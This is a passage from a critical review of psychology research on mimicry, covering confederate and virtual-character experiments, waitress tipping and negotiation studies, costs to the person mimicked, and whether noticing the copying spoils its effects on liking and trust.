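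A larger sample does not fix a flawed control. *Imagining is Not Observing* (2022), another paper that Kulesza co-wrote, reports an online experiment in which 292 participants did three short relaxation exercises, such as massaging their temples. Afterwards, some watched a video of a man doing the same exercise, while others looked at a photo of him for the same length of time. Those who saw the video liked him more (6.57 vs. 5.26 out of 9, d = 0.65). The sample is respectable, and a man in a recording cannot know the hypothesis or vary his warmth, which avoids two of the problems with confederates. But the man in the photo did not move at all, so participants may have liked him more in the video simply because he moved.

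Some video experiments do hold responsiveness constant. In one series that Wicher and colleagues describe, participants performed an action and then saw a clip of someone performing the same action or a different one. They felt more affiliation with people who mostly matched them, and more when the clip followed quickly. This is some of the better evidence that resemblance itself matters, but the situation is very artificial, since participants repeat instructed movements many times and may guess what the researchers are looking for. Wicher and colleagues also wonder whether such fast responses involve the same mental processes as copying someone's posture several seconds later in conversation.

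### Copying by computer characters

A computer-generated character avoids most of the difficulties with confederates. It has no expectations, it can copy with the same delay every time, and its voice and face can stay the same whether or not it copies. In the control condition, it can replay movements recorded from someone else, so it moves about as much as it does when copying.

Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, were the first to test whether a virtual character is more persuasive when it copies people's movements. Participants in immersive virtual reality listened to a character deliver a recorded argument about campus safety. The character either repeated the participant's own head movements four seconds later or replayed those of another participant. The copying character was more persuasive, and participants rated it more positively.

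This is a more direct test of persuasion than anything in the 1999 paper, and the copying required no social skill because the program repeated every movement. Bailenson and Yee write that participants could not explicitly detect the mimicry, but according to Wicher and colleagues, eight of the 69 did notice it and the researchers excluded them. The result therefore describes people who had not noticed the copying.

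Later attempts gave less consistent results. Verberne and others (2013) used the same copying method and found that participants liked and trusted the copying character more in some circumstances but not in others. Hale and Hamilton say the difference was between two characters, only one of which gained from copying, whereas Wicher and colleagues say it was between two tasks, with a gain in a later route-planning task but none in an investment game. Either way, copying did not reliably raise trust. When Verberne's group later combined mimicry with similar goals and a similar appearance, the results again varied with the measure of trust.

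Hale and Hamilton's two studies are the most careful in this group. The first found a small gain in rapport, and the second found none. Participants wore motion sensors on the forehead and upper back and sat at a desk opposite a life-sized character on a screen. Participant and character took turns describing photographs, as in the 1999 experiments. One character mirrored the participant's head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds, and the other replayed the recorded movements of a person from a pilot study.

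When the delay was one second, 11 of 36 participants (about 31%) noticed the copying, compared with one of 26 (about 4%) at three seconds. This agrees with earlier work in which people who were looking for virtual mimicry found it easiest to spot at one second. In the second study, which used only the three-second delay, eight of 48 (about 17%) noticed. The difference between the two studies at three seconds may be partly due to chance, since only one person noticed in the first. Participants in the second study also met two copying characters instead of one, so they had more chances to notice.

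Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who had noticed the copying, because they might have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. This left 50 participants in the first study, 25 for each delay. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the copying character an average of 0.69 for rapport and the other character 0.63 (p = .02). A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored an effect over no effect by only about three to one. The result would not have been significant after a standard correction for testing several ratings. The length of the delay made no significant difference to any rating.

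For the second study, they recruited people who identified strongly as European or as East Asian. Each participant met two characters who looked European and two who looked East Asian, and one of each pair copied the participant. They analyzed data from 40 participants, which gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on rapport in the first study. Copying had no significant effect on any rating, whichever group the character appeared to belong to. This time the Bayes factor for rapport favored no effect by 3.74 to one.

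Hale and Hamilton regard the second study as more definitive because they had fixed the analysis in advance, and they accept that the first result may have been a false positive. Still, average ratings of liking, rapport and trust were slightly higher for the copying characters, and the difference in trust came close to significance (p = .06). These data are compatible with a very small effect but hard to reconcile with one of 0.85 standard deviations, at least for copied head and torso movements.

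Wicher and colleagues count seven published papers of this kind, of which three report positive effects, two mixed effects and two none. One of the positive papers is Bailenson and Yee's. In another, Israeli participants reported more empathy, sympathy and liking for a character who appeared to be Palestinian when it copied their posture. In the third, a character copied participants' head movements after only 0.6 seconds and also nodded while they were speaking, and they preferred it to a character that did not copy. Two of the seven papers tested robots, not on-screen characters. One found no benefit from copied head movements. In the other, participants responded well to a robot that combined copying with verbal praise, but copying alone made no clear difference.

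Wicher and colleagues offer two interpretations of this tally. The characters may not yet be convincing enough, in which case better ones will produce the effect. Or mimicry alone may not be enough to make people like someone, and many of the positive results from confederate studies may be false positives.

There is some support for the first interpretation. The study with the 0.6-second delay based its timing on measurements of how people move in conversation, and it found a positive result. Hale and Hamilton also suggested that nods and livelier faces might strengthen the effect. However, participants in their null study had about as strong a sense that the characters were present as participants usually do in more immersive virtual-reality experiments. And if realism were the main obstacle, a clear success as early as 2005 would be surprising. The second interpretation seems at least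 as likely, though seven papers with such different tasks and machines aren't enough to settle the question. Counting positive and negative papers also ignores how large and how careful each study was, and the preregistered study found no effect.

How people are copied may matter too. *Imagining is Not Observing* cites a 2020 experiment, not among the seven, in which a virtual character copied people during conversation in one of two ways. When it copied them as a mirror would, they tended to rate it more positively than people it did not copy. When it copied them anatomically, moving its right arm when they moved their right arm, they rated it more negatively, although this copying is arguably more exact because it uses the same limb. The researchers concluded that people are pleased by visual resemblance, not by a match between the two people's motor systems. This fits the old classroom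 finding that rapport went with mirror-image postures but not with same-side ones. It cannot explain Hale and Hamilton's null result, because their characters copied people in the mirror-image way.

### Costs to the mimicked person

Most of these experiments measure what the mimicker gains, but a few test whether mimicry harms the person being mimicked. *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry* (Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that being mimicked makes people feel guiltier, lowers their self-esteem, and makes them more likely to lie to the mimicker.

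The evidence on guilt comes from six exploratory experiments by two members of the same team, with 414 participants in all. The researchers had expected mimicry to relieve guilt. In one experiment, a computer questionnaire crashed after the 49th question, and the experimenter told the student that she had lost 19 other people's surveys as a result. She then interviewed the student for ten minutes about the education system, and either copied the student's movements or sat still. Students she copied reported more guilt afterwards than the others did, with averages of 2.60 and 1.77 on a seven-point scale (p = .031). Average guilt was higher in the copied group in all six experiments, though the difference was small in the two that combined copied movements with copied words.

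The comparison with a still interviewer is as doubtful here as before. The extra guilt also may not be a harm. If copying made the student warm to the experimenter, the student would feel worse about ruining her work. An unscrupulous person could exploit this guilt, for example by asking for a favor at that moment, but the experiments did not test whether anyone would agree.

The 2021 study on lying was small, with 20 people in each condition. Participants who were mimicked were more inclined to deceive the mimicker, even though they liked the mimicker more. People tell polite lies to those they like, so the two findings need not conflict. A lie usually harms the person who hears it, so this effect seems to harm the mimicker more than the person being mimicked.

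The effect on self-esteem has been tested most carefully. An earlier experiment found lower self-esteem among people who had been copied, but it had only 21 participants per condition and p = .036. Hipsz and colleagues preregistered a larger experiment with 204 participants. An experimenter interviewed each of them by video call for ten minutes about close relationships and self-esteem. She repeated the participant's words and favorite phrases for the first five minutes, the last five minutes, the whole conversation or not at all. When she was not copying, she responded only with "yes" and "I understand".

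Participants then completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire scored from 1 to 4. The average was 2.77 for those she had copied early, 2.60 for those she had not copied, 2.48 for those she had copied throughout and 2.31 for those she had copied late. Only the difference between early and late copying was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = .002). Neither of these two groups differed significantly from the people she had not copied, so the experiment does not show whether late copying lowers self-esteem or early copying raises it.

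The earlier study compared people who had been copied with people who had not. The nearest equivalent in the study by Hipsz and colleagues is the comparison between copying throughout and no copying. That difference was not significant, and a Bayes factor favored no difference by about 3.4 to one. Hipsz and colleagues are therefore generous in saying that their findings are in line with the general trend of the earlier study.

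They suggest that copying late in a conversation may make people feel controlled or watched, and that the end of a conversation affects how they remember the rest. Participants may instead have reacted to the change in the interviewer's behavior. In the late condition, she said little but "yes" and "I understand" for five minutes, then suddenly began repeating the participant's phrases. Such a switch could be unsettling whenever it came, and participants she copied throughout never experienced it.

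## Does deliberate mimicry pay off in sales and negotiation?

The interviewer who repeated people's phrases in the self-esteem experiment was following instructions and had nothing to gain from it. But a waitress who repeats an order may get a bigger tip, and a recruiter who adopts a candidate's expressions may hire them for less. *Negotiation research you can use*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, advises people who want to build rapport to copy the other side subtly.

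When people use mimicry as a tactic, researchers can measure what it earns instead of asking for ratings. This is better evidence of influence, since leaving a larger tip costs the customer money and giving a higher rating doesn't. But the mimicker is also less neutral, because a waitress keeps her tips, while a confederate in an experiment has little stake in whether a participant likes her.

### Repeating an order

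In the best-known field study, a waitress copied only her customers' words, which makes it one of the closest to what a chatbot does. Van Baaren (2003), in *Mimicry for money*, had her repeat the order word for word to half of her customers, who left significantly larger tips. Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relays a news report in *Nature*, places the study in an American-style restaurant in the southern Netherlands. The waitress said something else positive to the other customers, such as "Coming right up!" When she repeated the order, her average tip almost doubled, to nearly three guilders (about $1.20).

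This difference alone could mean either that repetition pleases customers or that a brisk "Coming right up!" puts them off. The second experiment therefore added a baseline, the average tip before the study began, and tips after mimicry were larger than that too. The baseline helps, but customers were not randomly assigned to it, and the waitress may have been more attentive during the experiment than before it.

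Repeating an order also shows the customer that the waitress heard it correctly. In a follow-up, van Baaren compared repetition with two other ways of showing this, paraphrasing the order aloud and writing it down in front of the customers. Repetition still brought larger tips. Dutch restaurants include a service charge, so the tip is a reasonable measure of how pleased the customers were. The result suggests that the exact words matter, though for a customer who asks for a particular beer, hearing its name may also be the clearest confirmation.

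Wojciech Kulesza and others later varied when waitresses copied their customers. According to Hipsz and colleagues, the average tip in that study was twice as high with mimicry as without it, and copying at only the start or only the end of the meal was enough to raise tips. In a review chapter of Genschow and Cracco's *Automatic Imitation* (2025), Kulesza and Tanya Chartrand add that waitresses who copied customers at both points earned the most. Like confederates, the waitresses knew whom they were copying, and they also had a financial reason to be charming.

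### Copying words in a text negotiation

Text chat removes part of this problem, because the other side cannot see a smile or hear a warm voice. Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011), in *Early words that work*, had 66 MBA students in Thailand negotiate in pairs through a chat program. One student played a recruiter and the other a job candidate, and they had an hour to agree on eight terms of employment, each worth points. They wanted opposite things on two terms and the same thing on two others. Of the remaining four, two mattered more to the recruiter and two mattered more to the candidate. If the recruiter cares mainly about the starting date and the candidate about vacation, for example, both do better by trading one for the other than by compromising on both.

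Swaab and colleagues told some of the recruiters that successful negotiators copy their partner's emoticons, jargon, grammar and abbreviations, such as "y'know". They told half of these recruiters to do this only in the first ten minutes and the other half only in the last ten. They reminded the control recruiters and the candidates to keep their planning notes in mind.

Recruiters who copied early averaged 6,182 points, compared with 4,345 for those who copied late and 4,691 for those in the control condition. The gap between early and late copying is more than one standard deviation (p = .012). The difference between early copying and the control condition just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .056), though Swaab and colleagues call it significant. Late copying did no better than the control. The study had 11 pairs in each condition, and its evidence that timing matters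 is stronger than its evidence that copying beats not copying.

The recruiters didn't follow the instructions very closely, either. Those told to copy early reported copying 35% of the time in the first ten minutes and 28% in the last ten.

A second experiment tested 48 American and Dutch executive MBA students, this time without a control condition. Coders who did not know the conditions read the transcripts and counted each time a recruiter reused the candidate's words from a preceding sentence. If the candidate wrote "Is this a good time to talk?" and the recruiter answered "This is a great time to talk", that counted as one act of mimicry. Early copiers again outscored late copiers, by 6,183 points to 4,758 (p = .037).

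The copiers repeated surprisingly few phrases. In the first ten minutes, early copiers averaged 0.32 acts of mimicry a minute and late copiers 0.10, or about three repeated phrases compared with one. Two extra phrases seem unlikely to have been worth 1,400 points. Recruiters who were trying to copy probably also read the candidate's messages more closely, which alone might have helped them.

Swaab and colleagues predicted that early copying would work better because people decide at the start of an interaction whether to trust each other, and this first judgment affects what follows. The transcripts suggest a second reason. Early in the conversation, recruiters who were copying tended to repeat positive words such as "great" and "exciting". The more they did this, the more the candidates trusted them (r = .59) and the more points they earned (r = .61). Late in the conversation, they tended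 to repeat words such as "ok" and "agree", and the more they did this, the less the candidates trusted them.

Swaab and colleagues infer that echoing such words at the end makes negotiators defend their own interests less well. But a recruiter who writes "agree" in the last ten minutes is usually agreeing to something, so the low scores may come from the concessions rather than from copying the word. Similarly, "great" might build goodwill early on whether or not the candidate used it first.

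Candidates' trust in the recruiter averaged 5.83 out of 7 after early copying and 4.40 after late copying (p = .05). Swaab and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether the data fit the idea that timing affected the recruiter's points through trust. When they included trust in the model, the link between timing and points weakened (from .51 to .30) and was no longer significant, as we would expect if early copying earned points by building trust. This isn't proof, because the researchers did not vary trust themselves, and a pleasant negotiation could have produced both the trust and the points. Without a control condition, the experiment also can't show whether early copying raised trust or late copying lowered it.

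More worryingly, candidates who met an early copier trusted the recruiter more but earned 4,867 points, against 6,542 for those who met a late copier (p = .026). Nothing suggests that the early copiers were more honest, so this looks like a small, tentative example of undue trust produced by text alone.

### Copying movements across a table

Earlier, Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2008), in *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, had used the same recruitment exercise with 104 MBA students who negotiated face to face. In some pairs the recruiter copied the candidate's mannerisms, in others the candidate copied the recruiter's, and in the rest neither was told to copy. The mimickers learned of the technique about five minutes before they started. They were to lean forward when the other person did, for example, but subtly enough that the other person wouldn't notice.

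Pairs with a mimicker earned an average of 12,512 points together out of a possible 13,200, and pairs without one earned 11,739 (p = .02), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The more often people reported copying their partner, the more points the pair earned (r = .37).

The second study used a negotiation over a gas station in which no price alone could satisfy both sides. The buyer could pay at most $500,000, and the owner would not accept less than $553,000. But the owner was burned out, wanted to sail around the world, and would need a job on returning, and the buyer needed managers. A lower price plus a future job would therefore suit both, if the owner was willing to reveal these plans.

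Of the 15 pairs in which the buyer copied the seller, 10 reached such a deal, compared with two of the 16 control pairs (p = .002). Maddux and colleagues also asked both sides how much they had trusted and liked each other and how much rapport they had felt. Of these six ratings, only the seller's trust in the buyer rose with the amount of copying (p = .006), and the data were again consistent with copying leading to deals by increasing trust. Copying seems to have made sellers more willing to confide in buyers without making them like the buyers more.

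These are impressive results for instructions that take a minute to read, but the comparison may overstate the effect of mimicry. The mimickers had to watch the other person closely to copy them, while the control message directed people to their planning documents. A better control would have asked people to pay close attention to their partner without copying, since attention alone might help a buyer pick up hints of burnout. The mimickers had also just read that successful negotiators use the technique to get better deals, which may have made them more confident.

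Maddux and colleagues also mention a third study, larger than either of the other two, in which 56 pairs bargained over a single issue where one side could gain only what the other lost. Mimicry had no significant effect on the outcome. The researchers conclude that mimicry appears most effective when both sides can gain by sharing information.

### Who gains?

Copying could help a negotiator either by enlarging the total or by moving some of it across the table. The table gives the average scores from the three experiments that used the recruitment exercise. (The candidates' scores in Thailand are the joint scores minus the recruiters' scores.)

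| Negotiation | Recruiter | Candidate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, recruiter copied | 6,431 | 6,356 | 12,788 |
| Face to face, candidate copied | 5,639 | 6,628 | 12,267 |
| Face to face, control | 5,611 | 6,128 | 11,739 |
| Chat in Thailand, recruiter copied early | 6,182 | 4,982 | 11,164 |
| Chat in Thailand, recruiter copied late | 4,345 | 5,309 | 9,655 |
| Chat in Thailand, control | 4,691 | 5,291 | 9,982 |
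| Chat in the United States, recruiter copied early | 6,183 | 4,867 | 11,050 |
| Chat in the United States, recruiter copied late | 4,758 | 6,542 | 11,300 |

In face-to-face negotiations, mimicry raised the two sides' combined points, and the mimicker took most of the increase. Recruiters who mimicked the candidate earned 820 points more than recruiters in the control condition, while the candidates they mimicked earned 228 more. Candidates who mimicked the recruiter earned 500 more, and the recruiters they mimicked earned about the same as in the control condition. Kulesza and Chartrand's chapter describes this as a gain for both sides, but Maddux and colleagues themselves claim only that the mimicked side did not lose.

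The mimickers' individual gains are less certain than the joint gain. Scores varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of roughly 1,400 to 1,900 points, so neither the 820-point nor the 500-point gain would be statistically significant in a simple comparison. Both became significant only when Maddux and colleagues adjusted each person's score for their opponent's score.

In the chat experiments, this kind of adjustment makes it hard to see who lost. Swaab and colleagues report that mimicry did not harm candidates in Thailand, after adjusting the candidates' scores for the recruiters' scores. The adjusted analysis tests whether candidates did worse than expected given how well their recruiters did. If copying moves points from one side to the other, the adjustment can remove the candidates' loss. Before adjustment, candidates scored on average about 300 points lower than in the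 control condition, but with so few pairs this could easily be chance.

In the American experiment, the two sides' combined points were almost the same whichever way the recruiter copied, so the early copiers' advantage came at the candidates' expense. This is hard to reconcile with the null result for bargaining over a single issue. If copying can shift points between people when the total stays the same, it should have done so there too. Perhaps the early copiers used what they learned from trusting candidates to claim more on the terms where interests conflicted, which is impossible when price is the only issue. But Swaab and colleagues did not test this, and with 12 pairs in each condition the shift itself may not be reliable.

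Other research links copying to disclosure. Kulesza and Chartrand describe an interview study in which people were more willing to discuss personal topics when the interviewer copied only their words than when she also copied their gestures. The seller in the gas-station exercise benefited from being open, but with a less accommodating buyer, the same openness would have shown how desperate the seller was.

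Sometimes the mimicked person clearly benefits. Wicher and colleagues describe corporate interviews in which managers answered faster and received better evaluations when the interviewer copied their gestures. But in a 2009 experiment, people told to copy a speaker's facial expressions were worse at judging whether the speaker was lying about a donation to charity than people who refrained from copying. A negotiator who copies the other side may therefore win its trust but become easier to fool.

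### Customers and patients

In experiments on selling, copying people affects what they think of a product. In 2008, Robin Tanner, Chartrand and others had someone introduce participants to a new sports drink while either copying or not copying their posture, foot movements and ways of speaking. Copied participants rated the drink more highly and drank more of it. The effect was stronger when the mimicker said openly that they had a stake in the drink's success, though knowing that someone has something to sell is different from knowing that they are copying you.

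Kulesza and others later tested mimicry with a drink that tasted bad. Participants who were mimicked rated it more favorably and were willing to pay more for it. If mimicry only strengthened people's existing reactions, they should have disliked the drink even more.

Two other studies in Kulesza and Chartrand's review separate copying someone's manner from agreeing with them. In one, a confederate argued with students about whether to build a pub on campus, always taking the opposite side. The students found her more persuasive when she copied their movements. In the other, an interviewer stopped people as they left church and told them that she was not a believer herself but understood what they meant. Those she then copied rated her as more honest, friendly and modest. Both studies suggest that copying can improve people's impressions of the mimicker even when she does not share their opinions,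 but neither measured whether anyone changed their mind.

The 2014 cosmetics-shop study by Kulesza and others tested mimicry on real customers. A confederate posing as a saleswoman, with or without make-up, copied customers' movements, stayed still or did the opposite, such as leaning back when they leaned forward. Customers spent more and rated the service more highly when she copied them, and the benefit was larger when she wore make-up. But customers also spent more, and were keener to return, when she stayed still than when she did the opposite. Comparing mimicry only with the opposite movements would therefore have overstated its benefit. Of the 19 customers who said they would not come back, 18 had met the saleswoman when she wore no make-up and did the opposite of what they did. The study had no condition in which she moved naturally, so the earlier doubt about motionless partners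 applies here too.

The same research group has reported similar benefits in other services. Customers of a cable television company rated the service more highly after a technician copied them for as little as five minutes while installing the equipment. Shoppers and hotel guests thought employees who copied them were kinder, and they rated the company more highly. Hipsz and colleagues cite another study in which people were more willing to be represented by a lawyer who copied them.

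Kulesza and Chartrand say that several studies of clinical relationships support using mimicry in therapy, and Hipsz and colleagues cite research connecting mimicry in therapy sessions with milder symptoms afterwards. However, another chapter in the same book, which Maike Salazar Kämpf and Cornelia Exner wrote about psychotherapy, concludes that there is little evidence that imitation is useful there. An association between mimicry and recovery would not show that mimicry helps, because patients who are getting better may also be easier to get along with.

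### Larger and later tests

Kulesza and Chartrand, who ran many of these experiments, end their chapter by urging "great caution" in making recommendations. They point out that most of the work on the consequences of mimicry is at least ten years old, often with fewer than 20 participants per condition and p-values just below .05, and that most researchers did not preregister their studies or publish their data. They call for larger, preregistered replications, possibly across several laboratories.

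The negotiation studies have these weaknesses. The strongest result, 10 deals against two, comes from 31 pairs of students at one university, and Swaab and colleagues had only 11 or 12 pairs in each condition. In both papers, students bargained for points instead of real money, as part of a course. Maddux co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Van Baaren and others (2004) found that participants whose gestures an experimenter had copied picked up more of the pens that someone later dropped, and gave more to charity, even if the person who needed help was a stranger. *The spillover effect of mimicry* (Muniak, Genschow and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of generosity, with 460 people across two field experiments. An experimenter either copied people's words or behaved naturally, and then either she or someone else asked for a donation. People who had been copied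 were more likely to give, whoever asked, but they did not give larger amounts. Muniak and colleagues conclude from a Bayesian analysis that the effect is weaker than earlier research had assumed.

This is some of the better evidence that copying words can change what people do. The sample is much larger than those in the negotiation studies, the outcome was real money, and the comparison was with someone behaving naturally, not someone who sat still or gave curt replies. The effect was still present, but smaller than the restaurant results would suggest, so a doubled tip seems a poor guide to what a salesperson, or a company with a friendly chatbot, should expect from copying alone.

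Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues, in *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*, are directly replicating and extending the 2004 experiments. *Psychological Science* has accepted the paper in principle, which means the journal has reviewed the study's plan and agreed to publish the results whether or not they support the original finding.

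## What happens when people notice they are being copied?

Maddux and colleagues told their negotiators to copy the other person subtly enough that they wouldn't notice. Most psychologists also assume that mimicry stops working, or does harm, once the other person notices it, but few have tested this. Wicher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of only one study designed to find out what happens when people are aware that a partner may be copying their movements.

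They trace the assumption mainly to intuition. Comedians mock politicians by imitating them, and in the film *Single White Female* a flatmate's growing imitation of the heroine signals that she means harm. But the comedian exaggerates for an audience and the flatmate takes over the heroine's life, which is not much like crossing your legs a few seconds after someone else does.

### Spotting a copying computer

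The best evidence on detection comes from computer characters, because a program copies everyone in the same way. *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) began with a simplified Turing test. Participants in pairs tried to tell each other from a computer, with movement in a single dimension as their only clue. When the computer copied them, they did significantly worse than chance.

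Participants who noticed nothing would have done about as well as chance. These participants did worse, so they must have picked up on something and misread it. They probably sensed that one partner was moving as they did and took this as a sign that the partner was a person paying attention. If so, they noticed the match but didn't recognize it as copying.

People detect copying a little better when they know what to look for. In an earlier pilot study by Bailenson and others, participants shared a virtual room with two characters, one controlled by a person and the other by a computer. The researchers told them that the computer would copy their head movements and asked them to say which character was human. Only 60% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The copying was harder to spot when the delay was longer, up to eight seconds.

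The second experiment in the 2008 paper compared three ways of copying participants' head movements in all three dimensions. One character moved as a mirror image would, another moved in the same direction as the participant, and a third shifted the movement to a different axis, so that a nod might become a shake. Participants were most likely to detect the mirror image. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use mimicry, because people also seem to prefer mirror-image copying to same-side copying, according to the conference abstract *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*. Since same-side copying is harder to spot, detection probably doesn't explain why people like it less.

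According to Wicher and colleagues, about 11% of participants in the 2008 experiment noticed the copying. Those who did still found the character informative and tended to agree with it, but they rated it less trustworthy and less warm. Bailenson and his colleagues argue that people who catch a character copying them see it as a liar.

If that is right, noticing the copying damaged the character's reputation more than its argument. People may distrust a speaker and still accept what the speaker says, especially if the argument is sound or they already agreed on the topic. So noticing the copying does not necessarily protect someone from persuasion. But the ratings come from about a ninth of the sample, so they are imprecise.

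### Knowing about mimicry without noticing it

Wicher and colleagues count only one study, *Knowing that you mimic me*, which Wojciech Kulesza published in 2016 with Dariusz Doliński and P. Wicher, apparently the same Wicher who led the later review. Students came to a laboratory for an interview about their university's courses with someone they believed to be an intern. Before the interview, the researchers told some of them about mimicry through a description of a possible new course. One version said only that people copy each other, another added that copying makes people like the copier, and a third claimed, falsely, that it makes people dislike the copier. The rest read no description. The interviewer then either copied the student's posture and gestures or did not.

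Students who had read nothing, or only that people copy each other, liked the interviewer more when she copied them. Copying did not change how much students liked her if they had read about its consequences, whether the information was true or false.

Part of the change arose because students who had read about the consequences of mimicry liked a non-copying interviewer more than uninformed students did. Perhaps reading about copying and liking made them warmer to any interviewer, which left copying with little to add. If so, the information hid the effect of mimicry without making them resistant to it.

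None of the students reported noticing the copying, so the experiment tested knowledge of mimicry rather than detection of it. A person can know a lot about the chameleon effect and still miss a copied posture. People can also detect copying without having a theory about its effects, as participants in the 2008 experiment did, as far as we know. Wicher and colleagues say it is still unknown what would happen if students knew that this interviewer was copying them.

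Imagining being mimicked doesn't seem to have the same effect as experiencing it. In the first experiment in *Imagining is Not Observing*, participants liked a mimicker more when they experienced the mimicry, but not when they only imagined it.

Kulesza reached a different result in two further experiments, which Wicher and colleagues don't mention. Both varied whether participants knew about the chameleon effect, and the knowledge didn't reduce the effect in either. In *(Nie)świadomy kameleon* ("The (un)aware chameleon"), Kulesza (2016) complains that unawareness is "like a dogma" in research on mimicry.

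Researchers disagree even about what the interview experiment shows. Kulesza and Tanya Chartrand, in their chapter in Genschow and Cracco's book, cite it as an example of research suggesting that becoming aware of mimicry does not change the result. Wicher and colleagues cite it in their review as evidence that awareness can remove the benefit. Both readings are defensible, since the effect stayed intact when participants knew only that people copy each other, but not when they knew the consequences. Trzmielewska and colleagues simply list both of Kulesza's 2016 papers among the studies in which people liked the copier more.

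The three relevant experiments all come from one researcher's group, and their results conflict on whether it matters that people know they are being copied. Kulesza and Chartrand call the effect of awareness "unclear", which seems right.

### Copied drawings and copied perfume

People often notice when someone copies their choices, and their reaction is clearer in these cases. Wicher and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kristina Olson and Alex Shaw in which adults, and children as young as five or six, disliked people who deliberately copied their drawings. Children of three and four did not mind. The dislike may therefore depend on an idea that develops around age five, such as that a drawing belongs to the person who thought of it, and is unlikely to be a simple reflex.

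In another study from 2011, Katherine White and Jennifer Argo found that people were likely to want to get rid of a product or exchange it after someone they knew had deliberately copied their use of it. A person whose friend starts wearing her perfume, for example, may stop wearing it. The reaction was stronger when the copier resembled the participant and when the product had a lot of symbolic value. It was also stronger among people who had a high need to be unique or whom the researchers had prompted to think of themselves as independent.

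White and Argo mainly measured what people did with the perfume, and someone can give up a perfume without turning against a friend. But people seem to expect copying to cause trouble. In a 2019 study by Jennifer D'Angelo and others, participants saw products that people in their social circle had customized, and then designed their own. They tended to make theirs different, particularly when the example came from a close friend.

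These studies concern deliberate, obvious copying, so they don't show whether people react the same way to a copied gesture. A drawing takes effort and expresses something about the person who made it, whereas most people don't care how they scratch an eyebrow. Opinions are probably closer to drawings in this respect, though agreement also flatters the person who had the opinion first.

### Why noticing might spoil the effect

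One explanation is that people feel deceived. Wicher and colleagues point to theories that deceivers lose whatever they gained once the other person detects the deception. Someone who realizes that a partner is copying her may conclude that the warmth was a technique and that the partner wants something. This fits the 2008 results well, because the ratings that fell were those of honesty and warmth. It also explains why some noticeable copying does no harm. Van Baaren's customers almost certainly heard the waitress repeat their order, yet they tipped her more. They had an innocent explanation, since waitresses repeat orders to check them.

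Deception doesn't explain the perfume, however. A friend who openly buys the same bottle has not tricked anyone.

Kulesza and his co-authors suggest that the cause is reactance, which is resistance to pressure on one's freedom to decide. On this view, students who had read that copying makes people like the copier felt that the researchers were telling them how to feel, and resisted. But reactance fits the interview results poorly. Students who had read that copying causes *dislike* should then have liked the copier more, and they didn't. It is hard to see what the students were resisting, as none reported noticing any copying. Reactance also doesn't explain why they became warmer to the interviewer who did not copy them.

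Kulesza and Chartrand mention a related idea, Persuasion Knowledge Theory, the idea that people adjust their response to a tactic when they recognize it as one. Because people must notice the tactic, the theory fits cases where they detect mimicry better than it fits the interview experiment.

Wicher and colleagues lean towards optimal distinctiveness theory, which the psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1991. It holds that people want both to belong and to be different from others, and look for a balance between the two. A stranger who copies someone a little gives them some sense of belonging while leaving them almost as different as before. A close friend is already similar, so further copying threatens the difference that remains. This would explain why copying by similar or close people bothered participants most, and why D'Angelo's participants avoided their friends' designs.

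But the desire to be distinctive doesn't explain the loss of trust in the 2008 experiment. A character that seems too similar should come across as irritating rather than dishonest, and a computer character is less likely than a close friend to threaten someone's identity. Felt deception may better explain reactions to copied movements, while distinctiveness may better explain reactions to copied choices.

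### The "sweet spot"

Wicher and colleagues combine detection and distinctiveness in the idea of a "sweet spot", where someone copies enough to please the other person but not so much that they notice or feel crowded. They illustrate it with the delay before a copied movement. If Bob scratches his eyebrow five minutes after Anna does, she won't connect the two. As the delay shrinks from about six seconds to about three, she likes him more, but if it shrinks further, she may realize he is copying her and like him less.

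This curve is hypothetical. It fits Hale and Hamilton's finding that participants noticed copying far more often at a one-second delay than at three seconds. It fits less well with the positive result for a character that copied people after only 0.6 seconds, which is close to the delay in natural conversation. Quick copying may look normal if the character otherwise behaves naturally. If so, people notice copying because something about it is odd, and the delay is only one thing that can be odd.

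For choices and opinions, delay hardly matters, because someone who prefers a painting on Monday will usually still prefer it on Tuesday. Wicher and colleagues suggest that the amount of copying might play the same role as delay. People might enjoy it when someone adopts one feature of a complicated design but object when someone adopts them all. Nobody has tested this properly.

Several findings suggest that copying can be excessive. Kulesza and Chartrand cite a 2023 paper by Janet Wessler and others on a "too-much-mimicry effect", in which strong mimicry reduced liking and trust compared with subtle mimicry in negotiations where one side's gain was the other's loss. Strong mimicry is presumably easier to notice, but people don't necessarily notice it. In the interview study where people disclosed more when the interviewer copied only their words, the researchers suggested that copying words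 and gestures together was an "overdose". They also suggested that doing both at once was too difficult for the interviewer.

In four experiments, Amy Dalton, Chartrand and Eli Finkel found that people had less mental energy left for other tasks when a partner's copying broke the usual social norms. We expect our peers to copy us, for example, but not people with more power than we have. Copying that breaks these norms may drain people without their being aware of it.

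However, the waitresses who copied customers at both the start and the end of the meal earned the largest tips, so more copying was better there. The idea of a sweet spot can also explain nearly any result, since researchers can attribute a lack of effect to too little copying and a backfire to too much. They can test the idea only when they can say in advance how much copying of a given kind works best.

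Copying is probably easier to notice in text than in person. A copied posture lasts only seconds, but a copied phrase stays on the screen, so the reader can scroll up and compare. A chatbot that repeats one informal word may go unnoticed, but one that copies every abbreviation and misspelling could look like a parody. This is a guess based on findings about people, and it would have to be tested in studies of chatbot users.

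### The participants whom researchers leave out

Researchers often interview participants after an experiment and exclude those who realized the confederate was copying them. This is reasonable for studying unconscious effects, but it means many of the published benefits apply only to people who did not notice.

Bailenson and Yee excluded about 12% of their participants for noticing the mimicry. Anyone who uses mimicry on the public, such as a salesperson, has to deal with the people who notice as well as those who don't.

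An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that copying raises liking by 0.4 points among people who don't notice it and lowers liking by 0.5 points among those who do. A study that excludes the second group will report a gain of 0.4. If 11% of people notice, the average effect on everyone is

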